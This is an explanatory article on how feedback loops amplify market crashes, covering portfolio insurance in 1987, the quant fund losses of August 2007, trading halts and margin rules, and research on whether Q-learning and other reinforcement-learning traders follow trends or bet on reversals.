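A rough calculation shows how the loop gain depends on the share of Monday's fall that the insurers' sales caused. A 10% fall required the insurers to sell at least $12 billion. On Monday they sold about $5.8 billion and the Dow fell 22.6%. If their sales caused all of that fall, and price impact is proportional to the amount sold, then $12 billion of sales would have lowered prices by another 47%. The loop gain would then be about 4.7, far above the threshold of 1. If their sales caused a tenth of the fall, the gain was about 0.5. The gain reaches 1 if they caused slightly more than a fifth.

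But this assumes that the insurers sold everything their programs called for. If they sold only a third of it, as they had by Friday, their sales would need to account for nearly two-thirds of Monday's fall for the gain to reach 1. The insurers made about 14% of Monday's sales in the two markets combined, but they may have caused a larger share of the fall, since sellers who must trade at any price may move the price more than others do.

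Portfolio insurers sold heavily in the hours when prices fell fastest. This timing is weaker evidence than it seems that their sales pushed prices down, because their rule would have made them sell then even if their sales had no effect on prices.

Tuesday provides a better test because the Chicago futures exchange stopped trading at 12:15, which prevented most insurers from selling. The Dow rose 125 points over the next 45 minutes. When futures trading resumed shortly after one o'clock, the insurers began selling again and the Dow lost almost 100 points in half an hour. The halt had other effects, such as hiding the very low futures prices that had been frightening buyers. Still, the episode suggests that the insurers did much to amplify the fall, though it can't show whether their own loop gain was above 1.

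Some of the damage may have come from a misunderstanding. The economist Merton Miller, quoted in *Crash Showed Danger of Insured Assets*, noted that some observers thought the public had mistaken the insurers' sales for sales by investors with bad news. A buyer who believes the seller has bad news will wait or offer less. Miller suggested that buyers might have come forward sooner if the insurers had announced their sales in advance.

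### August 2007: losses on a bet against recent moves

Twenty years later, several hedge funds that chose shares by computer lost large sums within a few days. Like the share-ranking strategy, these "quant" funds held as much short as long. The following week, the press reported that some of the most consistently profitable funds had lost between 5% and 30% for the month.

Because outsiders couldn't see what the funds held, Khandani and Lo (2007) simulated a simple strategy of the same general kind in *What Happened to the Quants in August 2007?*. Each day the strategy buys the shares that did worse than average the day before and shorts those that did better, in proportion to how far each share was from the average. If the average share rose 1% yesterday while share A rose 3% and share B fell 1%, it shorts A and buys an equal dollar amount of B.

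This strategy is the opposite of trend-following. It makes money when the previous day's price moves partly reverse, and it normally steadies prices because it buys what others are keen to sell.

The strategy had become much less profitable as more money went into similar strategies. Before trading costs, its average return fell from 1.38% a day in 1995 to 0.15% in 2006. Funds made up for such declines by borrowing. Khandani and Lo calculated that a fund would have needed leverage of about 8:1 in 2006 to match what the strategy earned in 1998 at the standard 2:1. At 8:1, a fund with $25 million of its own money holds $100 million of shares long and $100 million short.

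| Day in August 2007 | Return at 2:1 | Return at 8:1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tuesday 7th | −1.16% | −4.64% |
| Wednesday 8th | −2.83% | −11.33% |
| Thursday 9th | −2.86% | −11.43% |
| Friday 10th | +5.92% | +23.67% |
| Whole week, including Monday | −0.43% | −1.72% |

Khandani and Lo think Tuesday's losses began when someone quickly closed one or more large portfolios of this type. They suspect a fund or bank trading desk that had lost money on American mortgages and needed cash, so it sold what was easiest to sell. A general sell-off of shares is an unlikely explanation, because the S&P 500 rose on both Tuesday and Wednesday. The losses were also worst among medium-sized companies, where they expect these strategies to be most active.

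By Wednesday evening the losses were forcing other funds to sell. The fund with $25 million would have lost about $4 million, leaving $21 million to support $200 million of positions. To return to 8:1 it had to close about $32 million of them, by selling the shares it had bought, which were falling, and buying back those it had shorted, which were rising. The strategy usually trades against price moves, but these trades added to them. On Thursday the losses continued, and the S&P 500 fell by nearly 3%.

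On Friday most of the losses reversed. Khandani and Lo take this as the best sign that the earlier moves came from hurried selling, because news about the companies would have had a more lasting effect on their prices. A fund that had already reduced its positions missed part of the recovery. A fund with £100 of its own money and 8:1 leverage would have lost about £4 if it had kept its positions unchanged from Tuesday to Friday. If it had halved them on Wednesday night, it would have lost less on Thursday but ended the week about £10 down.

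Khandani and Lo returned to the question a year later in *What Happened To The Quants In August 2007?* (2008), using records of individual trades. They now dated the start of the trouble to July, when portfolios of shares that looked cheap relative to company accounts began a steady decline. They identified a short burst of selling on the morning of 1 August and a longer one on Monday 6 August, from the opening until about one o'clock. They believe that traders who normally take the other side of such orders also began to withdraw on 8 August. Anyone who took their place that day and held the positions for five days would have earned about 8% with 2:1 leverage.

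The second paper also tested the share-ranking momentum strategy, which lost about 31% at 8:1 leverage over 8 and 9 August. So a strategy that bet on long trends and one that bet against the previous day's moves both lost money in the same week. In both cases, other funds probably held similar portfolios and had to close them.

All of this evidence is indirect, because Khandani and Lo had no records of any fund's holdings or borrowing. They warned readers to be sceptical. But their account fits the timing, the rebound and the calm in the rest of the market better than the idea that the strategies had stopped working.

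### Separating the rule, the crowd and the borrowing

The selling in October 1987 and August 2007 has three possible causes: trading rules that react to prices, many funds holding the same positions, and borrowing that forces sales. People often describe both episodes as computers all selling at once, which doesn't distinguish between these causes.

The insurers followed a rule that required selling when prices fell. This was dangerous because many funds were following the same kind of rule. A few firms ran the programs for them, and three insurers made $2.8 billion of Monday's $4 billion of futures sales. Borrowing mattered less, because the pension funds had chosen to sell without pressure from lenders, although fears about unpaid debts did discourage buyers on Tuesday.

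Funds that trade by the same rule can cause trouble even if the rule ignores prices. Khandani and Lo imagine several large funds that buy every share with an odd identification number and short every share with an even one. If one fund needs cash and closes its positions quickly, odd-numbered shares fall, even-numbered shares rise, and the other funds lose money. This trading can produce momentum for as long as it lasts, even though none of the funds trades on trends.

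Borrowing can turn almost any strategy into one that sells after prices fall. Suppose an investor owns £90 million of shares, having borrowed £60 million to buy them, and the lender allows holdings of up to three times the investor's own money. If the shares fall 10%, the investor's own money drops from £30 million to £21 million. The limit is now £63 million, so the investor has to sell £18 million of shares, even if the plan was to hold them for ever. The insured pension fund sold the same amount, because the debt acts as the floor and the leverage limit acts as m.

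In a roughly similar episode in the summer of 1998, a Russian default caused heavy losses at Long-Term Capital Management and other hedge funds that traded bonds with borrowed money, and they too had to sell. Khandani and Lo simulated the same strategy that failed in 2007 over August and September 1998 and found almost no effect. They suggest that in 1998 fewer funds held both bonds and shares, less money followed share strategies of this type, and the funds using those strategies probably borrowed less.

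Testing a learned agent's response to rising and falling prices would reveal a rule like the insurers', but would make the strategy of August 2007 look stabilising. An experimenter would have to compare the agent's holdings with those of other agents, and check what happens when a lender demands repayment, to find the danger in that strategy. The distinction also matters for simulated AI wealth managers, which may sell during a fall without expecting it to continue.

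### Margin rules and trading halts

Margin is the money a trader must put up against a position, and a margin call is a demand for more after a loss. In October 1987 some professional traders could take a $130,000 position in index futures with $7,500, whereas buying the same value of shares required about $35,000. The Brady Commission wanted futures margins to be closer to those on shares.

The formula for forced sales shows why. If a trader has no spare cash and must stay at the minimum margin, m is about 17 for the futures and 3.7 for the shares. A 1% fall then forces the sale of about 16% of the futures position but only 2.7% of the shares. Strict margins therefore make a market more stable if they are in force before prices fall, but a lender who tightens them during a fall forces more sales.

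A trading halt, or circuit breaker, stops trading for a fixed time after a large move. The Commission recommended halts because they give firms time to settle their debts and show that they are solvent, give buyers time to work out what shares are worth, and remind funds that nobody can sell unlimited amounts quickly. If trading resumes at the same price, a fund following a rule like portfolio insurance still has the same shares to sell, so the halt helps only if more buyers have arrived in the meantime. Chicago's halt on the Tuesday is consistent with this, because share prices started falling again when the portfolio insurers came back.

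Exchanges still use halts often. On 6 November 2026 the Korean exchange stopped share trading for 20 minutes after its main index fell more than 8% within three minutes of opening. It was the tenth such halt of the year, according to The Korea Times' *Trading of KOSPI stocks suspended amid tech sell-off* (2026). Soon after trading resumed, the exchange restricted selling by computer programs, according to Xinhua's *S. Korean stocks plunge over 8 pct amid tech sell-offs* (2026). The exchange evidently thought the pause wasn't enough, though nobody knows how far prices would have fallen without it.

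Critics argue that halts can hasten selling. If trading stops at a fall of 8% and the market is already down 7%, a fund that needs to sell has good reason to sell immediately. Economists call this the magnet effect. Most of the research concerns a related safeguard, daily limits on how far the price of a single share or contract may move. The results conflict. *Statistical Properties and Pre-hit Dynamics of Price Limit Hits* (2015) describes a study of 439 Taiwanese shares that found a magnet effect at both the upper and the lower limit, and another study that found one in Korea. But in American Treasury bond futures, Arak and Cook found that prices tended to reverse as they approached the limit. *The cooling-off effect of price limits in the Chinese stock markets* (2018) calls the evidence controversial, and cites research from Tehran in which institutions contributed more to the magnet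 effect than other investors did.

There is less evidence on market-wide halts. *Critical Market Crashes* points out that France, Switzerland and Israel had strict circuit breakers in 1987 and still suffered some of the largest losses. This is a reason to doubt that halts prevent crashes, but we can't conclude that halts make crashes worse from a handful of countries that differ in many other ways. There is a stronger case that halts help keep firms solvent and payments moving than that they calm sellers.

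A trading halt triggered by a fall in the market index would not have helped the quant funds in August 2007, because the index rose on the first two days of their losses.

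## A Q-learning trader that buys because prices have risen

The portfolio insurers of 1987 and the quant funds of 2007 traded by rules that people had written. A reinforcement-learning trader learns its own rule from the rewards it earns, so the way it learns could make it follow trends even in a market that has none. Economists have worked this out most fully for Q-learning, a method Watkins developed in 1989 that is simple enough to analyse with algebra.

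### How Q-learning works

A Q-learner keeps a score for each action in each situation it can recognise. The score is an estimate of the total reward that will follow if the agent takes that action now and makes the best choices afterwards, with later rewards counting for less. After each action, the agent updates the score:

new score = (1 − a) × old score + a × (reward + γ × best score in the new situation)

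Here a is the learning rate, between 0 and 1, and γ is the discount factor for later rewards. Suppose a driver's score for taking the motorway is 10 and the learning rate is 0.1. If today's trip earns a reward of 20 and no later rewards are expected, the new score is 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 20 = 11. The update doesn't use a model of traffic or a forecast of tomorrow's conditions, so psychologists call this kind of learning model-free.

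An agent that always took the action with the highest score might never discover that another was better. Many Q-learners therefore choose at random, with higher-scoring actions more likely to be chosen. A setting called the temperature controls how random the choice is. At a low temperature the agent nearly always takes the highest-scoring action, and at a high one it chooses all actions about equally often.

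Watkins and Dayan proved in 1992 that the scores converge to the correct values if the agent keeps trying every action and its learning rate falls in a suitable way. Their proof covers one agent in an environment with fixed rules, so it doesn't apply to a trader whose orders change the prices it is learning from.

### From past returns to a position

Banerjee and Szydlowski (2025), in *Trading against Algorithms*, put a large Q-learner in a market for one risky asset. The learner can either buy a share or sell one short. The reward for buying is the return R, the price change plus the dividend, minus interest on the money tied up. The reward for selling is −R. The learner doesn't observe recent prices, dividends or anything else about the state of the market, so it has only one score for each action.

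It updates both scores at every step, including the one for the action it didn't take, because a buyer can work out that selling would have earned −R. If M is the higher of the two current scores, the updates are

buy(t+1) = (1 − a) buy(t) + a[R(t+1) + γM]

sell(t+1) = (1 − a) sell(t) + a[−R(t+1) + γM]

Let Q be the buy score minus the sell score. Subtracting the second line from the first removes M and leaves

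Q(t+1) = (1 − a)Q(t) + 2aR(t+1)

Applying this repeatedly, and ignoring the starting score, which fades away, gives

Q(t) = 2a[R(t) + (1 − a)R(t−1) + (1 − a)²R(t−2) + …]

The net score is therefore twice a weighted average of past returns, with the most recent return weighted most heavily. With a = 0.1, each return loses a tenth of its weight at every step, so its weight halves in about 6.6 steps.

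The learner's position depends on this score and the temperature T:

shares held = (1 − e^(−Q/T)) / (1 + e^(−Q/T))

This position lies between −1 and 1 and rises with Q. It is the average of the learner's random choices, as if many identical learners were trading together. A higher temperature makes the position respond less to the score. One sentence in Banerjee and Szydlowski's set-up wrongly reverses this relationship, but the formula is clear. The table shows a learner with a = 0.1 and T = 0.5 that starts with a score of zero.

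| Step | Return | Net score | Shares held |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | +1 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 2 | +1 | 0.38 | 0.36 |
| 3 | +1 | 0.54 | 0.49 |
| 4 | −1 | 0.29 | 0.28 |
| 5 | −1 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| 6 | −1 | −0.15 | −0.15 |

The learner buys more after each gain, sells after each loss and ends up short, much as a trend-following fund would. It does this because of its update rule, not because it has learned that following trends is profitable. Without the learner, expected returns in this market are constant, so past returns don't help predict future ones.

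An appendix to the paper helps confirm this. Banerjee and Szydlowski replace the Q-learner with a trader who has the same one-share limit and doesn't mind risk, but who chooses the best position. The extra volatility and predictable returns disappear, unless the market jumps between equilibria.

The result also holds if the learner updates only the score of the action it took. A return of R then raises the buy score by aR if it bought and lowers the sell score by aR if it sold. Either way the net score rises by aR, so the response is half as strong but in the same direction. Banerjee and Szydlowski expect other reinforcement-learning methods to behave similarly if they keep learning while they trade, since these also make buying more likely after it has been profitable. They give reasons for this but do not prove it.

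### How the learner's trades move the price

The other traders in the model are rational investors who dislike risk. They understand how the learner works and can infer its learning rate and temperature almost immediately from prices, dividends and their own trades.

The price is the value of expected dividends plus a risk premium, which is usually a discount that pays the rational investors for the risk of holding the asset. When the learner buys, these investors hold fewer shares and need less of a discount, so the price rises. P′ is the slope of the second term, the amount it rises for each unit of Q.

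Suppose good news about dividends raises the price directly by £1. The rise is a return, so it increases Q by 2a, and the learner's extra demand lifts the price by another 2aP′. That is a further return, which increases Q again. If x is the total rise, then

x = 1 + 2aP′x, which gives x = 1 / (1 − 2aP′)

The loop gain is 2aP′. When it is 0.5 the total rise is £2, and when it is 0.8 the total rise is £5. Every shock is multiplied by the same factor, so volatility is also two or five times what it would be without the learner's reaction. Wang's multiplier for a market without value traders has the same form, but its rounds follow one another over time, whereas the rounds here happen at the same instant.

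As the gain approaches 1, volatility grows without limit. Rational investors want less of an asset the more volatile it is, and at infinite volatility they would not hold another share at any discount. Nobody would take the other side of the learner's orders, so no price could balance supply and demand. Above 1, the formula gives a negative volatility, which is meaningless.

Banerjee and Szydlowski prove that the market in the model has an equilibrium in which the gain is below 1 whatever the learner's score. The model therefore shows how much a Q-learner can amplify shocks, but it can't show a market becoming unstable, because it assumes that prices have settled into an equilibrium that everyone else understands.

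The amplification can still be large. In one of their numerical examples, with a learning rate of 0.1, volatility peaks at about 5 when Q-learners make up 40% of the market, compared with 1.5 when there are none, which implies a gain of about 0.7. They chose the numbers for illustration rather than fitting them to a real market.

The gain also varies with the score. When Q is near zero, the learner has no strong preference, so a small return changes its position a lot. After a long run of positive returns, it holds almost a full share, so another one barely changes its position. Prices are therefore most volatile when Q is near zero, even though dividend news is no more variable than usual.

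Some evidence from real markets fits this. Boehmer, Fong and Wu found that more algorithmic trading caused more short-term volatility across 42 stock exchanges in 37 countries. But they studied algorithmic trading in general, and outsiders don't know which algorithms firms use, so this is weak evidence about Q-learners.

### Amplification without momentum

Returns in this market reverse at every horizon, most strongly at intermediate ones, so a researcher who searched past prices for momentum would find no sign of the large trend-follower. Good news pushes the price too high because the learner buys at the same moment. As its score fades, it sells the extra shares and the price falls back. In Hong and Stein's model, momentum traders prolong a rise by buying in the month after it, but here the learner's buying is already part of the first rise.

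The learner also loses money on average, since it holds the most shares when they are overpriced. Rational investors sell to it at those times and are always better off for its presence. Each loss lowers the score for buying, but the learner has no separate score for buying after a rise, so it can't learn to avoid buying then. Banerjee and Szydlowski assume it stays in the market, on the grounds that an algorithm may cost less than skilled managers. In practice, continued losses might drive out such a trader before it became large enough to matter.

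That changes when other investors have reasons of their own to trade. Suppose many people work in an industry where pay falls when the industry's shares do. They would want to short the shares as a hedge, even at a poor price. In the paper's main example, three-quarters of the rational investors want to hedge by selling and a quarter by buying. The sellers push the price down, so holding the asset earns a good return on average. The learner's buy score rises, and it becomes one of the buyers the sellers need.

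The learner can then make a profit, and the average welfare of the other investors also rises, even though prices are more volatile. The hedgers who sell get a better price, but the investors who were already buying from them lose because they now have a competitor. If the two groups' needs roughly cancel out, the learner goes back to losing money.

Banerjee and Szydlowski conclude that blanket limits on algorithmic trading may be misguided. Their example is a good reason not to treat volatility as a measure of harm. It is less reassuring about crashes, because it leaves out the main dangers. In their example, the rational investors foresee how the learner will react, and the gain can't reach 1. In 1987, many buyers seem to have misread the portfolio insurers' sales as a sign of bad news.

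### The same learning rule as a theory of human investors

Economists have long modelled investors who extrapolate from past prices. In the X-CAPM (Barberis, Greenwood, Jin and Shleifer, 2015), some investors expect price growth to match a weighted average of past price changes, and rational investors trade against them. That average plays the same role as the Q-learner's net score, and the model also produces excess volatility and reversals. But its volatility is constant, because the extrapolators' demand rises in a straight line without levelling off. Other models use extrapolation to explain bubbles and house prices. Such models often assume that investors extrapolate without explaining why, and in a lecture Barberis (2025) listed the source of the habit among the open questions.

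Barberis and Jin (2026), in *Model-free and Model-based Learning as Joint Drivers of Investor Behavior*, propose that reinforcement learning partly explains how investors behave. Neuroscientists have found brain cells whose activity tracks the gap between expected and actual reward, which also drives a Q-learner's updates. Many psychologists now think that people combine this model-free learning with model-based learning, which estimates how likely different outcomes are.

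In the simulations, an investor chooses each year what share of their wealth to put in the stock market, from 0% to 100% in steps of ten. The model-free part keeps a score for each of these 11 choices and, in the simplest version, updates only the score of the choice the investor just made. If the market rises 30%, an investor with 80% of their wealth in shares earns 24%, and one with 20% in shares earns 6%. Both become more likely to repeat their choice, but the effect is much stronger for the first. On average, investors therefore put more of their wealth in shares after a good year, although one who held few shares may continue to hold few.

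The model-based part keeps a list of past returns, each with a probability. It gives the latest return a probability equal to the learning rate and scales down the others. With a learning rate of 0.5, last year's return has a probability of a half, the one before a quarter, and so on. The investor then favours the holding that would do best if future returns followed these probabilities. This part therefore extrapolates from past returns, whereas the model-free part produces similar demand without forecasting.

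Barberis and Jin simulated 300,000 investors, each with a different random history of returns. Each year's return was independent of the last, so there were no trends to exploit. They tried 75 combinations of settings for each kind of learning. Higher past returns raised current holdings, and recent returns had the largest effect, in all 75 model-based cases and 73 of the model-free ones. At the average rates of decay, a return's influence halves in less than a year under model-based learning but in about ten years under model-free learning, which mainly changes one score at a time.

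This difference in memory could explain some odd facts about real investors:

- When surveys ask investors what they expect from the stock market, their answers mostly follow the last year or two, yet their holdings also depend on returns from long ago. Only the model-based part can answer a survey, while both parts influence holdings.
- For the same reason, investors who become more optimistic buy far fewer shares than standard theory predicts.
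- Returns that people lived through as investors affect them more than earlier ones, because model-free learning needs a reward the investor actually received.
- Many households leave their holdings unchanged for years. About 40% of the purely model-free investors kept the same allocation from one year to the next, against just over 10% of the purely model-based ones.
- Households with similar goals hold very different amounts of shares. In the simulations, luck rewards different early choices, and investors tend to stay with whatever worked.

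The best fit to survey and portfolio data gave model-free learning 62% of the weight. This shows that Q-learning could explain the facts but does not establish that it does. Models of inattentive investors also reproduce several of these facts, though they do badly on the effect of personal experience. A direct test would need records of many individuals' holdings and returns over many years. Barberis and Jin concluded in the 2023 version of their paper that model-free learning "plays a significant role" for some investors, but in the 2026 version they say only that it may.

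These simulated investors also have no effect on prices. The results are evidence that Q-learning produces trend-following demand, but they do not show whether enough people behave this way to move a market.

### When the learner can see more

The traders described so far know nothing about the state of the market when they choose. Barberis and Jin tested the effect of knowing it in a market where returns tend to reverse. The average yearly log return is −4% after a strong run, 6% after a weak run and 1% otherwise. Some learners used one set of scores or probabilities for all three conditions, while others could tell which condition they were in and kept a separate set for each. The table shows their average holdings of shares after 30 years.

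| Learner | After strong returns | After weak returns |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model-free, can't see the state | 60.5% | 49.8% |
| Model-free, sees the state | 49.2% | 59.4% |
| Model-based, can't see the state | 75.2% | 29.1% |
| Model-based, sees the state | 42.0% | 61.7% |

In a market where following trends loses money, learners that can't see the state follow them anyway, while those that can see it correctly become contrarians. So the same Q-learning update can produce either habit, depending on what information the agent has.

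But the correction is far from complete, even after 30 years. With these numbers, an investor who knew the rule would hold no shares after a strong run and put everything in shares after a weak one. The model-free learner that sees the state falls far short of this, partly because it has few years of experience of each condition and partly because it still makes some choices at random. It also had unusually helpful information, since the three conditions it could see were exactly the ones that determined returns, whereas the designer of a real trading agent has to guess which signals matter.

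In Banerjee and Szydlowski's main model, only the learner's own net score predicts returns. A learner that took its score into account could discover that buying is a bad idea when the score is high. It would then trade differently, which would change the price pattern it had learned from.

Dou, Goldstein and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of AI Trading*, study Q-learners with better information and a falling learning rate. Each learner chooses a schedule of how many shares to buy at every possible price, rather than only whether to buy or sell. The learners eventually adopt the best strategy available to a rational investor with no private information. The asset's payoff is drawn afresh each round, so there are no trends from one round to the next, and the learners don't learn to follow trends that don't exist.

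This result also depends on weak feedback. The proof requires, among other conditions, that four times the sensitivity of rewards to the learners' combined behaviour be less than the temperature. If the learners' trades affect one another's profits too strongly, the proof no longer guarantees that they settle down. And because the learners all end up with the same strategy, the profit of each falls towards zero as their number grows.

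Better information also helps in a related problem. Guarino, Jehiel and Symons-Hicks (2025) found in *Q-Learning and Algorithmic Market Making* that Q-learning dealers set competitive prices once they had a basic understanding of the market and could see outstanding quotes, whereas other researchers have found that Q-learners can learn to collude. More elaborate agents, such as the deep reinforcement-learning traders that *Deep Learning to Trade* (2025) places in a simulated market for ten American shares, typically receive market data as an input. The simplest Q-learner is therefore a poor guide to their behaviour.

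Whether the learning rate falls matters as much as the information. In Banerjee and Szydlowski's model the learning rate is constant, so the latest return always has the same influence. If the rate fell towards zero, each new return would change the score less than the one before, and the trend-following would fade. If training stopped, the score would freeze and the learner would hold the same position whatever prices did. The learner follows trends only because it keeps learning, so a test of the frozen agent would find no trend-following.

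Developers have a good reason to keep the learning rate high, though, because markets change and an agent that has almost stopped learning will keep trading as it did before the change.

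## Reinforcement-learning traders trained with and without bubbles

The simplest Q-learner buys after rises in any kind of market, because it can't see the market's state. In *Once Burned, Twice Shy?*, Zhu, Vyetrenko and colleagues (2023) ran an early direct test of whether experience determines if a trading agent follows trends. They gave a learner more information and a different learning method, then varied only the markets in which it trained. They concluded that an agent trained without bubbles bought as prices rose, while one trained with bubbles sold.

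### The simulated exchange

The experiment used ABIDES, a program that simulates a stock exchange order by order. It had one stock, whose fundamental value wandered but tended to return to its average. Most of the traders followed written rules:

- 50 value traders were the only ones who could see the stock's fundamental value, and they saw it only approximately.
- 500 noise traders each placed a few orders a day, in random directions.
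- 8 momentum traders bought when the average price over the last 5 minutes was above the average over the last 30, and sold when it was below. They set a limit on the price they would accept, so some of their orders went unfilled.
- 5 herding traders used similar signals but accepted any price, which let them move the market quickly.
- One market maker offered to buy and sell throughout the day.

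The herding traders turned small random price rises into bubbles. To burst a bubble, Zhu and colleagues stopped these traders from placing orders after 12,000 seconds (3 hours and 20 minutes), as a regulator might. The value traders' sales then brought the price down. For training without bubbles, they removed the herding traders. They counted a rise as a bubble if the short-term average price was above the long-term average and the price was more than 2% above value.

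The learner joined this market as another trader. Once a minute it received nine signals. Four were its holding, the imbalance between buy and sell orders waiting at the exchange, the last half-hour's volatility and the current price. The other five compared the average price over the last 5 minutes with the averages over the last 30, 60, 90, 120 and 180 minutes. It then bought a fixed number of shares, sold the same number or did nothing.

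Its reward was the change in the value of its cash and shares since the previous step, with no term for trends, bubbles or fundamental value. The training method, PPO, changes the policy in small steps.

### Results over 1,000 runs

Zhu and colleagues trained five agents, with bubbles in 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of their training scenarios. They then tested each agent in 1,000 runs of scenarios chosen to produce bubbles. The table compares the 0% and 100% agents. Bubble size is the average gap between price and value during a bubble, in the simulator's price units.

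| Measure | Trained with no bubbles | Trained only with bubbles |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average profit, as a share of starting cash | 44.6% | 98.8% |
| Average bubble size | 7,936 | 6,366 |
| Standard deviation of bubble size | 8,301 | 6,419 |
| Average bubble duration | 4,084 seconds | 3,029 seconds |
| Standard deviation of duration | 2,585 seconds | 2,026 seconds |

The average bubble was about a fifth smaller and a quarter shorter with the experienced agent. The number of bubbles also fell steadily as the share of bubbles in training rose. Differences across the five agents in the number, size and duration of bubbles were all statistically significant.

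Trading in a bubble remained risky even with experience, because profits varied widely between runs. The standard deviation of profit was 275% of starting cash for the agent with no bubble experience, and similar for the others. That is about five times the 54-point gap in average profit. If both agents' profits followed a bell curve with this spread, the experienced agent would do better in about 56% of randomly matched pairs of runs.

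The 1,000 runs also measure the effect of chance in testing but not in training. Zhu and colleagues describe one trained agent at each level of exposure, and a second agent trained the same way might have behaved differently. The number of bubbles falls steadily across the five agents, which makes it less likely that the pattern is due to chance.

### How they inferred the strategies

To find out what the agents had learned, Zhu and colleagues tested the two extreme ones in the same example scenario. Without either agent, a bubble began about 5,000 seconds into the day, peaked at more than 2.5% above value and ended at about 15,000 seconds.

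The agent with no bubble experience bought as the price rose, and the gap between price and value roughly doubled. It then lost heavily because it couldn't sell all its shares before the price fell. The agent trained only on bubbles began selling at about 5,000 seconds. The price stayed within 1% of value, so no bubble formed, and the agent made a large profit when the price dropped back.

Zhu and colleagues also used SHAP, a method that estimates how much each input pushed a decision one way or the other. The inexperienced agent relied most on the order imbalance and bought when buy orders outweighed sell orders. It also tended to buy when the price was rising against its 60-minute average. They called this a short-term momentum strategy. The experienced agent, which they called a value trader, relied mostly on how the price compared with its 120- and 180-minute averages and tended to sell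 when it had risen far above them.

The term "value trader" needs qualifying, because the agent's nine signals did not include fundamental value. The agent traded against long price moves, which in this market usually meant buying below value and selling above it. It could also have learned roughly what the stock was worth from the price, since value moved within a range of only about 1% in the example. In a market where value changed permanently, the same policy might sell a stock whose price had risen because its value had.

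The two agents had the same learning method, signals and reward, so the difference must come from the markets they trained in or from chance differences between training runs. That is evidence against the idea that reinforcement learning makes agents follow trends whether or not that is profitable. Zhu and colleagues suggest that in calm markets, following short trends lets a trader keep up with changes in the stock's value. But those markets still contained eight momentum traders, so the experiment doesn't show what the agent would have learned in a market with no momentum.

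### What one learner in a scripted bubble can show

Zhu and colleagues conclude that the inexperienced agent amplifies bubbles, but only the single example supports this directly. The main results compare the five agents with one another, not with a market without a learner. The researchers chose test scenarios that had produced bubbles, yet even with the inexperienced agent, more than 35% of runs had none. Adding any trader can change the course of a simulation, so these bubbles may have disappeared by chance. Still, the experiment gives much better evidence that bubble training reduces bubbles than that calm training makes them worse.

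The experienced agent was also tested on the same kind of bubble it had trained on. The same scripted traders drove the price up in training and testing, and the time limit guaranteed that they would stop. Betting against such a bubble is safer than betting against a real one, which can continue until the trader runs out of money. An agent needs a position worth about twenty times its cash to gain 99% of that cash in a day from a 5% price move. Zhu and colleagues describe no margin calls, which might have forced the agent to buy back the shares it had sold short at the peak price.

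The fixed order size also affects the trend-follower, which lost heavily in the example partly because it could sell only a set number of shares each minute. With larger orders it might have made a profit while pushing the price down faster for everyone else. The time limit makes it impossible to tell whether the herding and learning traders together would have taken the market past the point of instability.

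All the tests used bubble scenarios, so they don't show whether the experienced agent's caution hurts its performance in calm markets. Zhu and colleagues also suggest that learning could cause a cycle, in which a crash teaches traders to suppress bubbles until the memory fades. This is plausible, but no agent in the experiment forgot what it had learned.

Each test had only one learner. Many copies of the trend-following agent would raise the loop gain, G, but many copies of a contrarian could also destabilise the price. In the small model, if contrarians who react to the latest price change push G below K/2 − 1, the price jumps back and forth across value by ever larger amounts.

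### "Trend investors" that bet on reversals

Learners can become contrarians without any training on bubbles. Wilkinson, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *A Network Simulation of OTC Markets with Multiple Agents*, simulated a market with no central exchange, where every trade goes through a dealer. The default market has ten dealers, ten value investors and five learners that each have their own neural network. The researchers called the learners "trend investors" because they base their decisions on past prices.

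Each learner sees the last 512 prices and chooses whether to buy, sell or do nothing. If it trades, it also chooses whether to hold the position for 100, 250 or 500 steps, and its reward is the profit on that trade. The learners use deep Q-learning, in which a neural network estimates the score of each action instead of looking it up in a table. All the learners train in the same market.

After training, the learners tended to sell when the price was near the top of its past range and buy when it was near the bottom. Wilkinson and colleagues attribute this to the value investors, who have fixed price targets and trade more the further the price is from those targets. Half of the targets cluster around 80 and half around 120, which keeps the price fairly close to 100. A learner that sells at 115 can therefore expect to buy back for less. Its sale also lowers the price, leaving less profit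 for the other learners.

The researchers also simulated a crash by cutting every value investor's target by 20%. The price fell too far and then partly recovered. They attribute the overshoot to dealers getting rid of unwanted shares and to the learners' strategy, but don't separate the two effects. Their software lets a user remove the value investors after training, which would be a useful way to test whether the learners keep betting on reversals when nothing limits the price.

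In *Deep Learning to Trade*, Gufler, Sangiorgi and Tarantino found similar behaviour in a market with more realistic prices. They estimated investors' demand for ten American stocks from 1982–2021 data. Part of that demand comes from sentiment and other influences that outsiders can't see. When this part is unusually high, the price is too, and both tend to fall back. A trader who understood the market would hold less of the stock at such times.

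The learner has to discover this from its returns. Each period it sees the share price and information about the company, such as its profitability, then chooses what fraction of its wealth to hold in the share. It can't borrow or sell short. The researchers compared it with a rational trader who sees the same information, knows exactly how the market works and allows for the effect of its own orders. For all ten shares, the learners held more when the expected return was higher, as the rational trader would.

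The reinforcement-learning traders allowed only partly for their own effect on the price. When one learner's wealth grew from 1% to 10% of the value of all the company's shares, it reduced the fraction of its wealth held in the share by 28 percentage points, while the rational trader reduced it by 37. This matters for stability because a trader that underestimates its effect on the price places orders that are too large, even if it correctly predicts which way the price will move.

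### When nothing pulls the price back

In all these markets, something pulls the price back towards value. *Learning AI Agents, Market Makers, and Stress in Automated Markets* (Aldridge, 2026) analyses how profit-seeking learners behave without such a pull. It models an automated market, a type common in cryptocurrency trading, where a formula sets the price. News moves the price permanently, and a fixed group of herd-followers buys after every rise and sells after every fall.

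Profit-seekers can join the herd for one period, trade against it or stay out. Their own price impact cancels out on average over a purchase and the following sale, so they can profit only from the herd's next move. The expected profit from joining is

profit = H × q − fee

where H is how far the herd moves the price and q is the chance that the next price move has the same direction as the last. Trading against the herd earns −H × q − fee, which is always a loss. So no profit-seeker becomes a contrarian in this model, however much it learns.

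In Aldridge's example, H is 0.3 and the fee is 0.2. When only the herd-followers trade, q is 0.62 and a profit-seeker who joins them loses about 0.015. If all the profit-seekers join, their trades raise q to 0.72 and each gains about 0.016. Joining is therefore profitable only if more than about 21% of the profit-seekers do it. In Aldridge's simulations of learners, the share joining fell to about 1% when it started at 15%, and rose to 98% when it started at 40%. In the second case, the average run of falling prices lengthened from 2.62 periods to 3.59.

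Two groups of identical learners could therefore end up with opposite habits in the same market if they started from different points. The herd amplifies falls by making them last longer, but it doesn't destabilise the market, because it reacts to the direction of the last move and not its size. Its push on the price never grows, and every run of falls eventually ends.

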